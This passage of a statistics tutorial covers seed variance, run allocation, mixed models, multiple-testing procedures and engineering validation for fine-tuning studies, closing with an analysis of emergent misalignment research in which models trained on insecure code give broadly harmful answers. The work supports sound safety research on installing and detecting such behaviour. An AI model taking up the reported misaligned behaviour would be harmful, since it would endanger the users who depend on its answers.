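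The same recipe can score very differently when trained with different seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so they built five more training datasets to improve it. After that, they trained one recipe three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. The usual margin of error for a benchmark of that size, ±3.4 points, does not include this variation. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either.

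Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. The standard deviation of these scores is 4.4 points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 28 points if scores are normally distributed. They may not be, since two scores are near 76 and the third, near 69, could reflect an occasional failure.

Variation also depends on what the team measures. All three Greek runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so the seed made no visible difference to that outcome. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, found a similar contrast in small agents that search for a ball in a grid world. The study trained two types of agent with 30 seeds each and tested every finished agent three more times. Randomness in testing accounted for 25 percent of the variance between seeds when the measure was the difference in final success rate between the two types, but 76 percent when it was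 a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. Retesting changed the verdict for 8 of 30 agents. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 11 seeds with the success rate but 93 with the verdict. A pass mark applied to each checkpoint is also sensitive to randomness in testing.

An estimate of the variation between runs can also mislead if it comes from another recipe. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates this variation from five runs of a small model, after subtracting the error from the limited test set, and finds it up to three times as large at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes. Two studies of training models on sequences of matching brackets before ordinary text also differ in how much their runs varied. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters gained 1.9,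 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds, so a single run would have been enough to see the effect. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which used smaller models and several languages, reports unexpectedly high variance between three runs of identical setups. The 3-billion-parameter study attributes its stability to large batches, which fits the OpenEuroLLM result, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

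Finally, a team should check what its seed changes. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights, but a software detail kept the training data in the same order in every run. The paper notes that its standard deviations are therefore lower bounds. A team also cannot measure each source of randomness separately and add up the results. For image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that the quality score's standard deviation was 0.336 when only the training noise varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. Independent, additive sources would combine to 0.50, but varying all three together gave 0.438.

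### How many runs per recipe

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between more recipes and more runs of each. Suppose it tests *m* recipes with *k* pairs of runs each. The variance of the average effect is

*V*(recipe)/*m* + *V*(pair)/(*mk*),

where *V*(pair) is the variance of one organism–control pair, including its prompts. More recipes reduce both terms, but more runs per recipe reduce only the second. Runs are worth adding only because a new recipe usually costs more than another run. If *c*(recipe) is the cost of preparing a recipe and *c*(pair) the cost of training and testing one pair, the best number of pairs per recipe is

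*k* = √[ *c*(recipe) *V*(pair) / ( *c*(pair) *V*(recipe) ) ].

In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use this formula, which they credit to the statistician Cochran, to study AI agents that carry out research ideas. They had agents write several independent programs to implement a written idea for improving a classifier. Accuracy varied by about one percentage point between programs for the same idea. The training seed mattered much less, and at least 69 percent of the programs scored the same with all three seeds tested. One seed per program was therefore best, and a second was worthwhile only if writing a program cost more than about 9.5 or 13 times as much as a training run, depending on how the agents worked.

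In the agreement study, *V*(pair) is 0.0032 + 0.0010 = 0.0042 and *V*(recipe) is 0.0025. If preparing a recipe costs ten times as much as one pair, the formula gives 4.1 pairs per recipe. The design with five recipes and four pairs each has a standard error of 0.027 and costs 70 units, where one unit is the cost of a pair. For about the same cost, the team could test six recipes with one pair each, for a standard error of 0.033, or three recipes with thirteen pairs each, for 0.031. Both are worse, but not by much, so the team doesn't need precise inputs to the formula.

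If a new recipe takes only as many units as one pair, the answer changes to 1.3. Twelve recipes with one pair each would then use 24 units and give a standard error of 0.024, while five recipes with four pairs each would use 25 units and give a standard error of 0.027.

The formula leaves out degrees of freedom, which are another reason to use more recipes. A 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side with three recipes, 2.8 with five and 2.2 with twelve. But with one pair per recipe, the team can't tell whether differences come from the recipes or from chance variation between runs. To find out, it needs at least two pairs for some of the recipes.

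### Nested and crossed designs

Runs are nested in recipes because each run belongs to only one recipe. Prompts can be crossed with checkpoints, meaning every checkpoint answers the same prompts. Crossing helps comparisons because some of the error from shared prompts cancels out. A good plan for the agreement study is to give both models in a pair the same prompts and use different prompts for different pairs.

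The benefit disappears when the claim extends to new prompts and the effect varies between prompts. In the grid-world study, the maps play the role of prompts. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that estimating the difference between the two types of agent to within ±5 points requires 21 seeds if the claim covers only the 64 maps in the test, but 178 if it extends to new maps. Using more maps would take much less compute than training that many agents.

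Results can look too reliable when an analysis treats the combinations in a crossed design as independent samples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests 36 ways of wrapping a question in extra text, built by combining six options for one part with six for another. Treating them as 36 independent samples gave a reliability of 0.629, while the correct analysis gave 0.257. Likewise, a team that combines five datasets with two training methods has ten recipes but only five independent samples of a dataset and two of a method.

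Repeating a measurement within one cell of the design has a similar limit. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate text, explains that any peculiarity of the prompt and model stays the same across repeated requests. High agreement between repeats therefore supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

### Analysing the results

For a balanced design, the simplest analysis works well. The team averages the pairs within each recipe and runs a t-test on the recipe averages, as in the example with five recipes. Krishnamachari recommends starting with this kind of averaging for nested data because it makes the sample size obvious.

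A **mixed model** is more flexible. It estimates the average effect and the variance at each level together, so it can handle recipes with different numbers of runs or prompts that only some checkpoints answered. For the agreement study, the model would predict the log-odds of agreement from these parts:

- an overall level and an overall effect of the training
- a deviation for each recipe in its level
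- a deviation for each recipe in its effect
- a deviation for each checkpoint
- a deviation for each prompt.

The third part is easy to forget, but leaving it out means assuming that training has the same effect in every recipe, which usually makes the standard error for a family of recipes too small.

Models of this kind also suit studies in which several later runs branch from one earlier run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats these branches as repeated measurements of the earlier run. It either gives each earlier run its own deviation in the model or calculates standard errors that allow for correlation among that run's branches.

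A mixed model can't make up for missing data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks to estimate how reliably a combined safety score ranks models. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879, which excludes very little. Hardy and colleagues use Bayesian mixed models for benchmarks where many combinations of model and scaffold are missing. They warn that if two parts of the data share no model or scaffold, the priors will still produce a comparison between them, but the data will not support it.

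A **hierarchical bootstrap** avoids assuming a normal distribution. The order of resampling is important:

1. Draw five recipes at random from the five, allowing repeats.
2. For each recipe drawn, draw its pairs of runs in the same way.
3. For each pair drawn, draw its prompts in the same way.
4. Calculate the average effect, repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times, and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

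If the team resampled only the prompts, the interval would describe only the existing checkpoints. Even the full procedure tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when there are few recipes. With five recipes, there are only 126 distinct ways to draw five with replacement, ignoring order. If the team resamples only whole recipes, the interval extends about 1.75 standard errors on each side, compared with 2.78 for the t-test. With fewer than about ten recipes, the t-test is safer.

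### When the budget allows only two or three recipes

An estimate of the variance between so few recipes is nearly worthless, so the team can do a sensitivity analysis instead. It chooses defensible recipes that differ as much as possible in the ways most likely to matter, takes each through the last phase and reports every result. In phase 4, for example, it could test its detection tool on one organism trained on transcripts and another trained on documents, since the detection studies described earlier found large differences between the two. If the tool works on both, the claim becomes considerably stronger. If it works on only one, the conclusion depends on the recipe.

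The team shouldn't use contrasting recipes to estimate typical variation, because it picked them to be different. Yang and Park, for example, first chose seven pretrained models that ranged from the worst to the best, then sampled 43 at random. The pretraining seed explained 89.9 percent of the variance among the seven, compared with 73.6 percent among the 43.

Social scientists have developed a larger version of this approach, called multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the defensible choices at each step, run every combination and report the distribution of results. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reviews the reasons for doing this. In one study, 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. Their estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).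 In another study, the choices that researchers could identify explained only 2.6 percent of the variance between results.

A full multiverse is rarely feasible when each combination requires a training run rather than a few seconds of statistics, since five choices with two options each already make 32 recipes. The results also depend on which options are included. Balaji and colleagues cite the criticism that most published multiverses do not justify their alternatives, so weak options can dilute a real effect or exaggerate the disagreement. Important choices can also be left out. In a study where AI agents analysed data freely, researchers recovered 1,120 decisions, and about a third did not fit the categories the researchers had prepared in advance.

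### What an average over recipes means

The nested model treats recipes as a random sample, but researchers don't choose them at random. They copy recipes from earlier papers and adjust them until they work. Five recipes from one team probably resemble one another more than recipes from five teams would, so the model may underestimate how much recipes vary.

The objection is correct, but ignoring the variance between recipes would mean assuming it is zero. A better response is to say which of three things the team wants to estimate.

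The first is the average over the five recipes. Because this treats the recipes as fixed, their variance does not contribute to the standard error, which is 0.014. This needs no assumption about a population of recipes, but the claim covers only those five. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, treat scoring rules and answer keys the same way. They average a comparison over a declared set of settings, state that the result applies only to that set, and declare a tie when the settings disagree.

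The second is the average over similar recipes that the team could have written. Its standard error is 0.027, from the earlier calculation, and its 95 percent interval is 0.03 to 0.17. For this interval, the team assumes that its five recipes are interchangeable with the ones it didn't write. It can make this assumption more believable by writing down a procedure for producing recipes and following it. Ning and colleagues do this by fixing the description of an idea and letting agents write new programs for it. The instructions, the budget and the agent define the population, so anyone with access to them can draw another sample. A team could also give several colleagues a one-page description of the intended behaviour and ask each to write a recipe independently.

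The third is the effect in the next recipe, which is often what readers care about most. This effect varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the average is also uncertain, so the 95 percent prediction interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26. The team can therefore have good evidence that this kind of training causes spread on average and still be unable to promise that a new recipe will cause any.

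An average can also hide a disagreement worth reporting. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared language models on a set of science questions. Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B when the prompt contained no solved examples and 16.6 points ahead when it contained two. Averaging the two results gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead, which matches neither result. Across four benchmarks they found 16 such reversals, and averaging would have produced a single winner in 15 of them.

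Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding what to average, which the team should apply before it sees the results. If the setting is part of the claim, as in "accuracy with two examples", the team reports each setting separately. If the setting is not part of the claim and any value would have done equally well, the team averages over it. When in doubt, it reports the settings separately, because the only loss is some statistical power. In the agreement study, the team should average over the random seed and the exact wording of the training examples. It should report results for transcripts and documents separately, because readers who want to use a result will need to know which kind of training produced it.

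## Judging all phases as one validation

Once a team has tested every phase, it has several p-values and usually wants one verdict. For the original checkpoint in the agreement study, phase 2 gave a p-value of about 0.003 and phase 3 about 0.002. Suppose phase 4 gives 0.03. Multiplying the three p-values would not give the correct probability that all three results are false positives.

### Why pass rates do not multiply

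Suppose the training has no real effect, but 5 percent of such studies contain a shared artefact, such as a judge that mistakes vague answers for agreement. Each phase passes with probability 0.8 if the artefact is present and 0.05 if it is absent. The chance that any one phase passes is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875.

Cubing this figure suggests that all three phases pass 0.07 percent of the time. The correct probability is

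0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.05³ = 0.0257,

or 2.6 percent, which is 38 times as high. Multiplication works only if each factor takes the earlier passes into account. Here the first phase passes 8.75 percent of the time, the second passes 39 percent of the time when the first has passed, and the third passes 75 percent of the time when both have. The chances rise because each pass makes it more likely that the artefact is present.

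The artefact also limits how much evidence the passes provide. Suppose each phase would pass with probability 0.8 if the effect were real, independently of the others. One pass is about 9 times as likely with a real effect as without one. Three passes are 20 times as likely (0.512 / 0.0257), whereas cubing the separate pass rates would give 760 times. The second and third passes together only about double the evidence from the first.

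Multiplying p-values is a mistake even when the tests are independent. Three p-values of 0.05 have a product of 0.000125, but when there are no real effects, a product that small occurs 0.6 percent of the time, because many other combinations, such as 0.001, 0.25 and 0.5, give the same product. Fisher's method, one of the global tests that Hemerik (2026) covers in *Multiple Testing*, corrects for this, but it tests only whether there is an effect in at least one phase. With p-values of 0.0001 for installation and 0.5 for both spread and detection, it gives a combined p-value of 0.002, even though neither spread nor detection showed an effect.

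The right procedure therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | Procedure | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Every phase holds | Intersection-union test | Making the claim when at least one phase has no real effect |
| These particular phases hold | Fixed-sequence, gatekeeping, graphical or closed testing | Naming any phase that has no real effect |
| The recipe chosen in an earlier phase works | Combination test with closed testing | Approving a recipe that has no real effect |

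### When every phase has to hold

The claim "this training installs agreement, the agreement spreads, and the tool detects it" is false if any part is false. So the intersection-union test requires every phase to pass at the 5 percent level, with no correction for multiple tests. The p-value for the whole claim is the largest p-value from any phase, here 0.03.

If the claim is false, at least one phase has no real effect. The team can make the claim only if that phase passes, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring the other phases to pass as well cannot raise this probability, however strongly the results are correlated. *Familial inference* (2022) credits this result to the statistician Berger, who proved it in 1982.

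The actual error rate is often far below 5 percent. For example, two independent tests with no real effect in either both pass only 0.25 percent of the time (*Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, 2021). Some statisticians therefore suggest a more lenient threshold for each test, an idea that *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions with approval. The US drug regulator (FDA) rejects it in its 2022 guidance on trials with several endpoints. The FDA's position suits phased studies better. If installation and spread are so strong that they almost always pass, the error rate of the whole verdict is that of the detection test, so running each test at 7 percent would give a 7 percent error rate.

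The strict rule reduces power. The FDA calculates that two independent tests with 80 percent power each have a 64 percent chance of both passing. For three such tests the chance is 51 percent, and each would need about 93 percent power to raise it to 80 percent. Dependence between the tests can also raise it, because a checkpoint with strong agreement probably also shows more spread. If passes tend to occur together, three tests with 80 percent power each have between a 51 and 80 percent chance of all passing.

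All the p-values must have the same scope. In the previous section, the phase 3 p-value was 0.002 for the checkpoint but 0.12 for the recipe. A claim that every phase holds for the recipe therefore fails, regardless of the results of phases 2 and 4.

### Reporting whichever phases hold

Most teams would also want to report that installation worked if spread did not. Each phase is then a claim of its own, and the team needs to control the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5 percent equally, which leaves 1.7 percent for each of three phases. **Fixed-sequence testing** avoids the division:

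1. Write down the order of the tests before seeing any data.
2. Test the first phase at the 5 percent level.
3. If it passes, test the next phase at the full 5 percent, and continue in the same way.
4. Stop at the first failure, and treat no later phase as confirmed.

This works because the team can report a false positive only if the earliest phase with no real effect passes, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

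The drawback is that one early failure keeps all later results from counting. In the FDA's example, the first test has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second result does not count, although it would have passed with a Bonferroni correction. This matters less in a fine-tuning study, where a failed installation usually leaves the later results hard to interpret anyway.

A fixed sequence confirms all the phases exactly when the intersection-union test passes, because both require every p-value to be at most 0.05. A team that plans a fixed sequence can therefore make the joint claim if every phase passes and a smaller claim if only the early phases pass.

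Each gate between phases has to require statistical significance, though the team can keep the effect-size requirement as well. If a gate requires only a large effect, a phase could pass with a large estimate and a p-value of 0.2, and the proof would no longer cover the next phase.

**Gatekeeping** works better when some phases do not depend on each other. In the agreement study, phases 3 and 4 both need a successful installation, but the detection tool could work even if the agreement never spreads. Gatekeeping sorts the hypotheses into ordered families. Qiu, Yu and Guo (2026) distinguish two types in *A Graphical Framework for Testing Hierarchically Structured Hypothesis Families*. Serial gatekeeping opens the next family only if every test so far has passed, while parallel gatekeeping needs just one pass in the current family.

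The agreement study could put phase 2 in one family and phases 3 and 4 in the next. If phase 2 passes at 5 percent, the team can test the other two with Holm's procedure, which compares the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, if that passes, the larger with 0.05. Both phases would pass with p-values of 0.002 and 0.03, but neither would with 0.03 and 0.04, although both would then pass in a fixed sequence.

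In parallel gatekeeping, the team cannot hand on the full 5 percent if only some of a family's tests pass, because the tests that did not pass also carried a risk of a false positive. If a family of *n* tests uses a Bonferroni correction at a total level *a*, and *r* of them pass, the team can hand on *a* × *r*/*n*. Qiu, Guo and Sarkar (2026), in *A Family-Level Graphical Gatekeeping Procedure with Iterative Retesting*, build on this rule and prove that their procedure controls the family-wise error rate however the p-values depend on one another.

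**Graphical testing** makes these transfers explicit:

1. Give each hypothesis a starting level, with a total of at most 5 percent.
2. Draw arrows that show where a hypothesis's level goes if it passes. The shares leaving any one hypothesis add up to at most 100 percent.
3. Find a hypothesis whose p-value is no higher than its current level. Record it as passed, move its level along the arrows, and remove it. Any arrow that led to it now leads to where its own arrows went.
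4. Repeat until no remaining hypothesis passes.

Suppose the team trains one organism recipe on transcripts and another on documents, and tests installation and spread for each. Both installation tests start at a level of 0.025 and both spread tests at zero. The table shows what happens if each level moves in full to the next hypothesis.

| Step | Hypothesis | p-value | Current level | Level moves to |
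|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcripts install agreement | 0.004 | 0.025 | Spread from transcripts |
| 2 | Agreement from transcripts spreads | 0.020 | 0.025 | Installation from documents |
| 3 | Documents install agreement | 0.040 | 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05 | Spread from documents |
| 4 | Agreement from documents spreads | 0.030 | 0.05 | None left |

All four hypotheses pass. If the p-value in step 2 had been 0.030, only the first would have passed, because the significance level for document installation would have stayed at 0.025. The arrows can change the results this much, so the team has to fix them before it sees the data. The plan also has to name the test within each family and the rule for transferring its significance level because, as Qiu, Yu and Guo point out, the same diagram of families can describe either serial or parallel gatekeeping.

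**Closed testing** is the most general of these methods. The team tests every combination of null hypotheses, including each one alone, each pair ("neither spread nor detection is real"), and so on. A phase passes only if the team rejects every combination that includes its null hypothesis. The adjusted p-value for a phase is the largest p-value among those combinations.

The team can make a false positive only if it rejects the combination of all the true null hypotheses and no others. That combination is itself true, so a valid test rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. Holm's procedure is closed testing with a Bonferroni test for each combination.

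Three phases make 7 combinations and ten make 1,023, but the team can choose a more powerful test for each combination, for example one that resamples the data to account for correlations. The FDA cautions that resampling usually needs large samples, which a study with five recipes does not have. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) notes that some closed tests can reject the combination of all the hypotheses without rejecting any single one. The team would then know that some phase had an effect, but not which one.

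### Why dependence is not a problem here

Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The Sequential Rejection Principle of Familywise Error Control*, give one proof that covers all four methods. The proof requires two conditions. First, more passes must never make the thresholds for the remaining hypotheses stricter. Second, when every real effect has passed and nothing else has, the next step must have at most a 5 percent chance of adding a false positive.

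Everything that passed before the first false positive in any study was real. By the first condition, that false positive would still have passed if all the remaining real effects had passed before it. By the second condition, that happens at most 5 percent of the time.

In graphical testing, the significance levels of the remaining hypotheses never add up to more than 5 percent. The chance of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each one, so the 5 percent limit holds however the tests are correlated.

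These proofs assume that each p-value is valid. Hemerik defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it is at most *c* is no more than *c*, for every *c* from 0 to 1. In the artefact example, each test at the 5 percent level passed 8.75 percent of the time without a real effect, so those p-values were invalid, and no procedure in this section would make them valid.

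The phase 2 test also has to keep its 5 percent error rate whichever recipe phase 1 chose, so a claim about that recipe needs fresh runs on fresh prompts.

### Choosing a recipe and confirming it in one test

The usual way to get a valid p-value is to discard the scores that chose the recipe, but clinical trials have a method that keeps them. Many trials compare several treatments or doses, select one midway and confirm it on new patients, much like choosing a recipe and testing it with fresh runs. Bauer and Köhne introduced the combination test that these trials use in 1994, and Bretz and colleagues applied it to treatment selection in 2006.

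Friede, Stallard and Parsons (2020), in *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection*, set out the method together with closed testing. With recipes in place of treatments, it works like this:

1. In stage 1, compare every recipe with a control and choose one.
2. In stage 2, compare new runs of the chosen recipe with new runs of the control. This gives the p-value *p*₂.
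3. For each combination of recipes that includes the chosen one, calculate a stage 1 p-value, *p*₁, corrected for the number of recipes in that combination.
4. Combine each *p*₁ with *p*₂, using the inverse-normal rule below.
5. Approve the recipe only if every combined p-value is small enough, usually at most 0.025 for a one-sided test.

The inverse-normal rule turns each p-value into a score on the standard normal scale and adds the scores:

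*Z* = *w*₁Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*₁) + *w*₂Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*₂), with *w*₁² + *w*₂² = 1.

If there is no effect and the stages are independent, *Z* also follows a standard normal distribution. The p-values have to be one-sided. Otherwise, an increase in stage 1 and a decrease in stage 2 would count as agreement.

Suppose the best of the six recipes has a one-sided p-value of 0.02 in stage 1. A Bonferroni correction for six recipes raises it to 0.12. Fresh runs of the recipe then give 0.01. With equal weights,

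*Z* = (1.175 + 2.326)/√2 = 2.48,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. The combinations with fewer recipes have milder corrections and therefore smaller p-values, so the recipe passes. Without the correction, the team would have reported 0.001.

The fresh runs alone gave a p-value of 0.010, so the old data helped only a little. If the corrected stage 1 p-value had been above 0.17, including stage 1 would have weakened the result. The result also depends on the weights. If they reflect one original run and four fresh ones (*w*₁² = 0.2 and *w*₂² = 0.8), the combined p-value is 0.005. The team has to fix the weights in advance, or it could pick the ones that give the lowest p-value.

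The gain can be larger with fewer candidates. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Designs and Group Sequential Analysis*, simulated a cancer trial that chose between two doses and then tested the chosen one at two time points. When both doses worked equally well, their method had 83 to 92 percent power, 8 to 10 percentage points more than a design that discarded the stage 1 data. Its false-positive rate was 2.3 to 2.4 percent, under the 2.5 percent limit. Hampson and Jennison (2014), in *Optimizing the data combination rule for seamless phase II/III clinical trials*, found that the choice of final test can change the power substantially, so a team should simulate its options before choosing one.

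Real trials also use this method. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline, quotes one that tested the drug crofelemer. The trial chose the best dose in its first stage and confirmed it in the second, using the inverse-normal rule and closed testing.

The error guarantee holds for any selection rule, even a subjective one, which is an advantage for fine-tuning studies. Friede and colleagues still recommend writing the rule down in advance, because the team cannot otherwise calculate statistical power.

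However, unlike fixed-sequence or graphical testing, the combination test needs a stage 2 p-value that is still valid given the stage 1 result. The p-value is not valid if some of the chance variation in stage 1 carries over to stage 2. This can happen in clinical trials when patients from stage 1 are still under observation after the selection. Guo and colleagues count everything that happens to those patients as stage 1 data, no matter how late. Likewise, in a fine-tuning study, every measurement of a checkpoint trained before the selection should count as stage 1 data, even if the prompts are new.

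This applies to the control as well. Suppose the team compares one original run and four fresh runs with the same control run. If run-to-run variation is the only source of error, the two comparisons have a correlation of 0.63. If both scores are also normally distributed, the combined p-value in the example would be about 0.026 instead of 0.007, and the recipe would fail.

The p-value for each stage also has to include run-to-run variation, not just the luck of the prompts.

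A valid combined p-value can be significant even when the second-stage evidence is weak. Bretz, Rantell and Koch warn in *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials* that, after some design changes, rejecting a null hypothesis across all stages may not be enough to show a convincing effect. For example, if a team changes the training data between stages, the evidence could come entirely from runs on the old data. The team should therefore report the estimate from the second-stage runs separately.

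### Validation hierarchies in engineering

Engineers have a different tradition of judging many tests as one validation. They often cannot test a complete system under the conditions that matter most, such as a nuclear reactor during an accident. Instead, they test materials and components, then subsystems, and use a computer model to predict how the whole system will behave. At each level, they calibrate the model by adjusting its unknown parameters to fit measurements, and validate it by comparing its predictions with other measurements.

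A Bayesian network can connect the levels. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Kapusuzoglu, Mahadevan and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Level Bayesian Calibration of a Multi-Component Dynamic System Model*, apply such a network to the rotor blades of gas turbines. Let *ψ*₁ be the parameters that affect the component tests, *ψ*₂ the additional parameters of the system, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ the data from the two levels. If the datasets are independent given the parameters,

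*p*(*ψ*₁, *ψ*₂ | *D*₁, *D*₂) ∝ [*L*(*D*₁ | *ψ*₁) *p*(*ψ*₁)] × *L*(*D*₂ | *ψ*₁, *ψ*₂) *p*(*ψ*₂),

where *L* is the likelihood of the data and *p* is a probability distribution. The part in square brackets is what the component tests reveal about *ψ*₁, and it becomes the starting point for the system level. If the component tests leave a parameter uncertain, that uncertainty carries over into the prediction for the system.

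A simple version for the agreement study would use phase 2 to predict phase 3. Phase 2 found an effect of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7. Suppose each point of extra agreement about medicine leads to 0.5 points about other subjects, and the uncertainty in this ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2. The predicted spread is 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. Its variance, if the two sources of uncertainty are independent, is

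0.5² × 2.7² + 8² × 0.2² + 2.7² × 0.2² = 4.7,

so the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

The same calculation shows how much each measurement matters to the final prediction. The standard deviation would fall only to 1.6 points if the team measured the phase 2 effect perfectly, and to 1.4 if it knew the ratio perfectly. Learning more about the ratio would therefore help slightly more than adding prompts to phase 2.

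Engineers use this kind of sensitivity analysis to decide how much weight a lower-level test deserves. *Towards Improving the Predictive Capability of Computer Simulations* (Xie, Alsafadi and Wu, 2021) describes a method by Li and colleagues that scores each lower-level model on how well it matches its own data and how strongly it affects the system's response. A component model that fits its data very well can still contribute little to the final judgement if the system hardly depends on it.

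Xie and colleagues average two sets of predictions, one from before calibration and one from after, and weight each by how well it matches the validation data. If the calibrated model has a 75 percent probability of being more accurate than the uncalibrated one, its predictions get 75 percent of the weight.

For nuclear applications, *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) bases the applicability of a test on its relevance, its scaling (whether results from a small facility apply to a full-sized plant) and the uncertainty in its data. Some of the probabilities in the network come from expert judgement, so the final figure depends partly on what the experts believed.

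### What carries over to fine-tuning studies

In *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) treat validation as a gradual growth of trust, in which a new test counts for more than one that repeats an earlier test. Asking what each test adds also works well in fine-tuning studies.

One test with a new instrument can add more evidence than any number of further phases with the old one, as the artefact example shows. After three passes, the results were 20 times as likely with a real effect as without one. If a fourth phase uses the same biased judge and also passes, the ratio is still 20, because the artefact produces passes as easily as a real effect does. If the team instead has people grade the answers, and this test has the usual 5 percent false-positive rate whether or not the artefact is present, a pass would raise the ratio to about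 320.

Engineers also check whether a disagreement at a lower level matters for the final result. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Babuška and colleagues of how a structure responds to loads. Different experiments gave different estimates of the material's stiffness, so the researchers calibrated their model separately on each experiment and compared the predictions they cared about. A fine-tuning team can do the same with two defensible recipes. If installation rates differ but the detection tool performs equally well on both, the difference may not matter for the final claim.

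The practice of using lower-level tests in place of the final one does not carry over to fine-tuning studies. Oliver and colleagues stress that a match between a model and measured quantities is not, on its own, evidence about unmeasured ones. Extrapolation becomes reasonable when the model rests on a trusted theory, such as the conservation of energy, and engineers use its less certain parts only within the range where they have tested them.

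*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) addresses a situation that looks even more like a phased study. Each component's output is the next component's input. Engineers have no measurements of the whole chain, but they have measurements and a simulation of each component and know how they fit together.

Fine-tuning has no comparable theory. The ratio of 0.5 in the agreement study was invented, and we don't know enough about language models to derive the real one. The evidence so far suggests that no single ratio exists. For example, two of Szablewski and colleagues' submarine models showed their quirk about equally often, yet the logit lens revealed it far more clearly in one than in the other. Further training also changes the weights that produced the earlier result, whereas a turbine blade stays the same when engineers install it.

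A team could try to measure the link between installation and spread by taking recipes through both phases and comparing the results, but it would need many recipes. If five recipes showed a correlation of 0.8, the approximate 95 percent interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99. Even a precise estimate would apply only to recipes like the ones in the sample, so the team would still have to run the later test for a new kind of recipe.

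## Reading reported significance in studies of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. In many later studies, as in the agreement study, researchers install the behaviour and then test what causes it, what removes it or how further training changes it. Most of the p-values in these studies are calculated with answers or prompts as the unit of analysis, while many of the claims are about recipes or models.

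### Selected questions and pre-registered ones

The original study is best known for a misalignment rate of 20 percent. Both Schreiber and Goldstein and Nadaf point out that this rate comes from eight questions the researchers selected. The rate was 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions.

The eight selected questions also bring out more misalignment in new runs, so luck alone does not explain the gap. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, training on insecure code lowered the average alignment score by 11.7 points out of 100 on the selected questions and by 6.5 points on the other 48. The selected questions are useful for comparing models, but results on them overstate how often a model misbehaves on questions in general.

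The effect also varies widely among the eight questions. It was 32 points when the model had to name a wish and 30 when it had to imagine ruling the world, but only 2 or 3 on questions about boredom and an annoying husband. The first two questions account for 60 percent of the total effect. With about 800 answers per model, the difference between the two checkpoints on these eight questions is beyond doubt. But for a claim about other questions, the sample size is eight. The average of the eight differences is 12.9 points, with a standard error of 4.2 and a 95 percent interval from 3 to 23. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the eight questions are not a random sample.

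### Twelve models and two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a broader test to compare the effects of training on insecure and secure code, and applied it to 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They report two seeds for every model except a small one. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge model scored each of the 720 answers from 0 to 10. The effect is the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code.

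| Model | Effect with first seed | Effect with second seed | Significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
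| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Neither |

The other six models showed no significant difference in any run.

Like the p-value in phase 2 of the agreement study, each of these covers only the two checkpoints compared.

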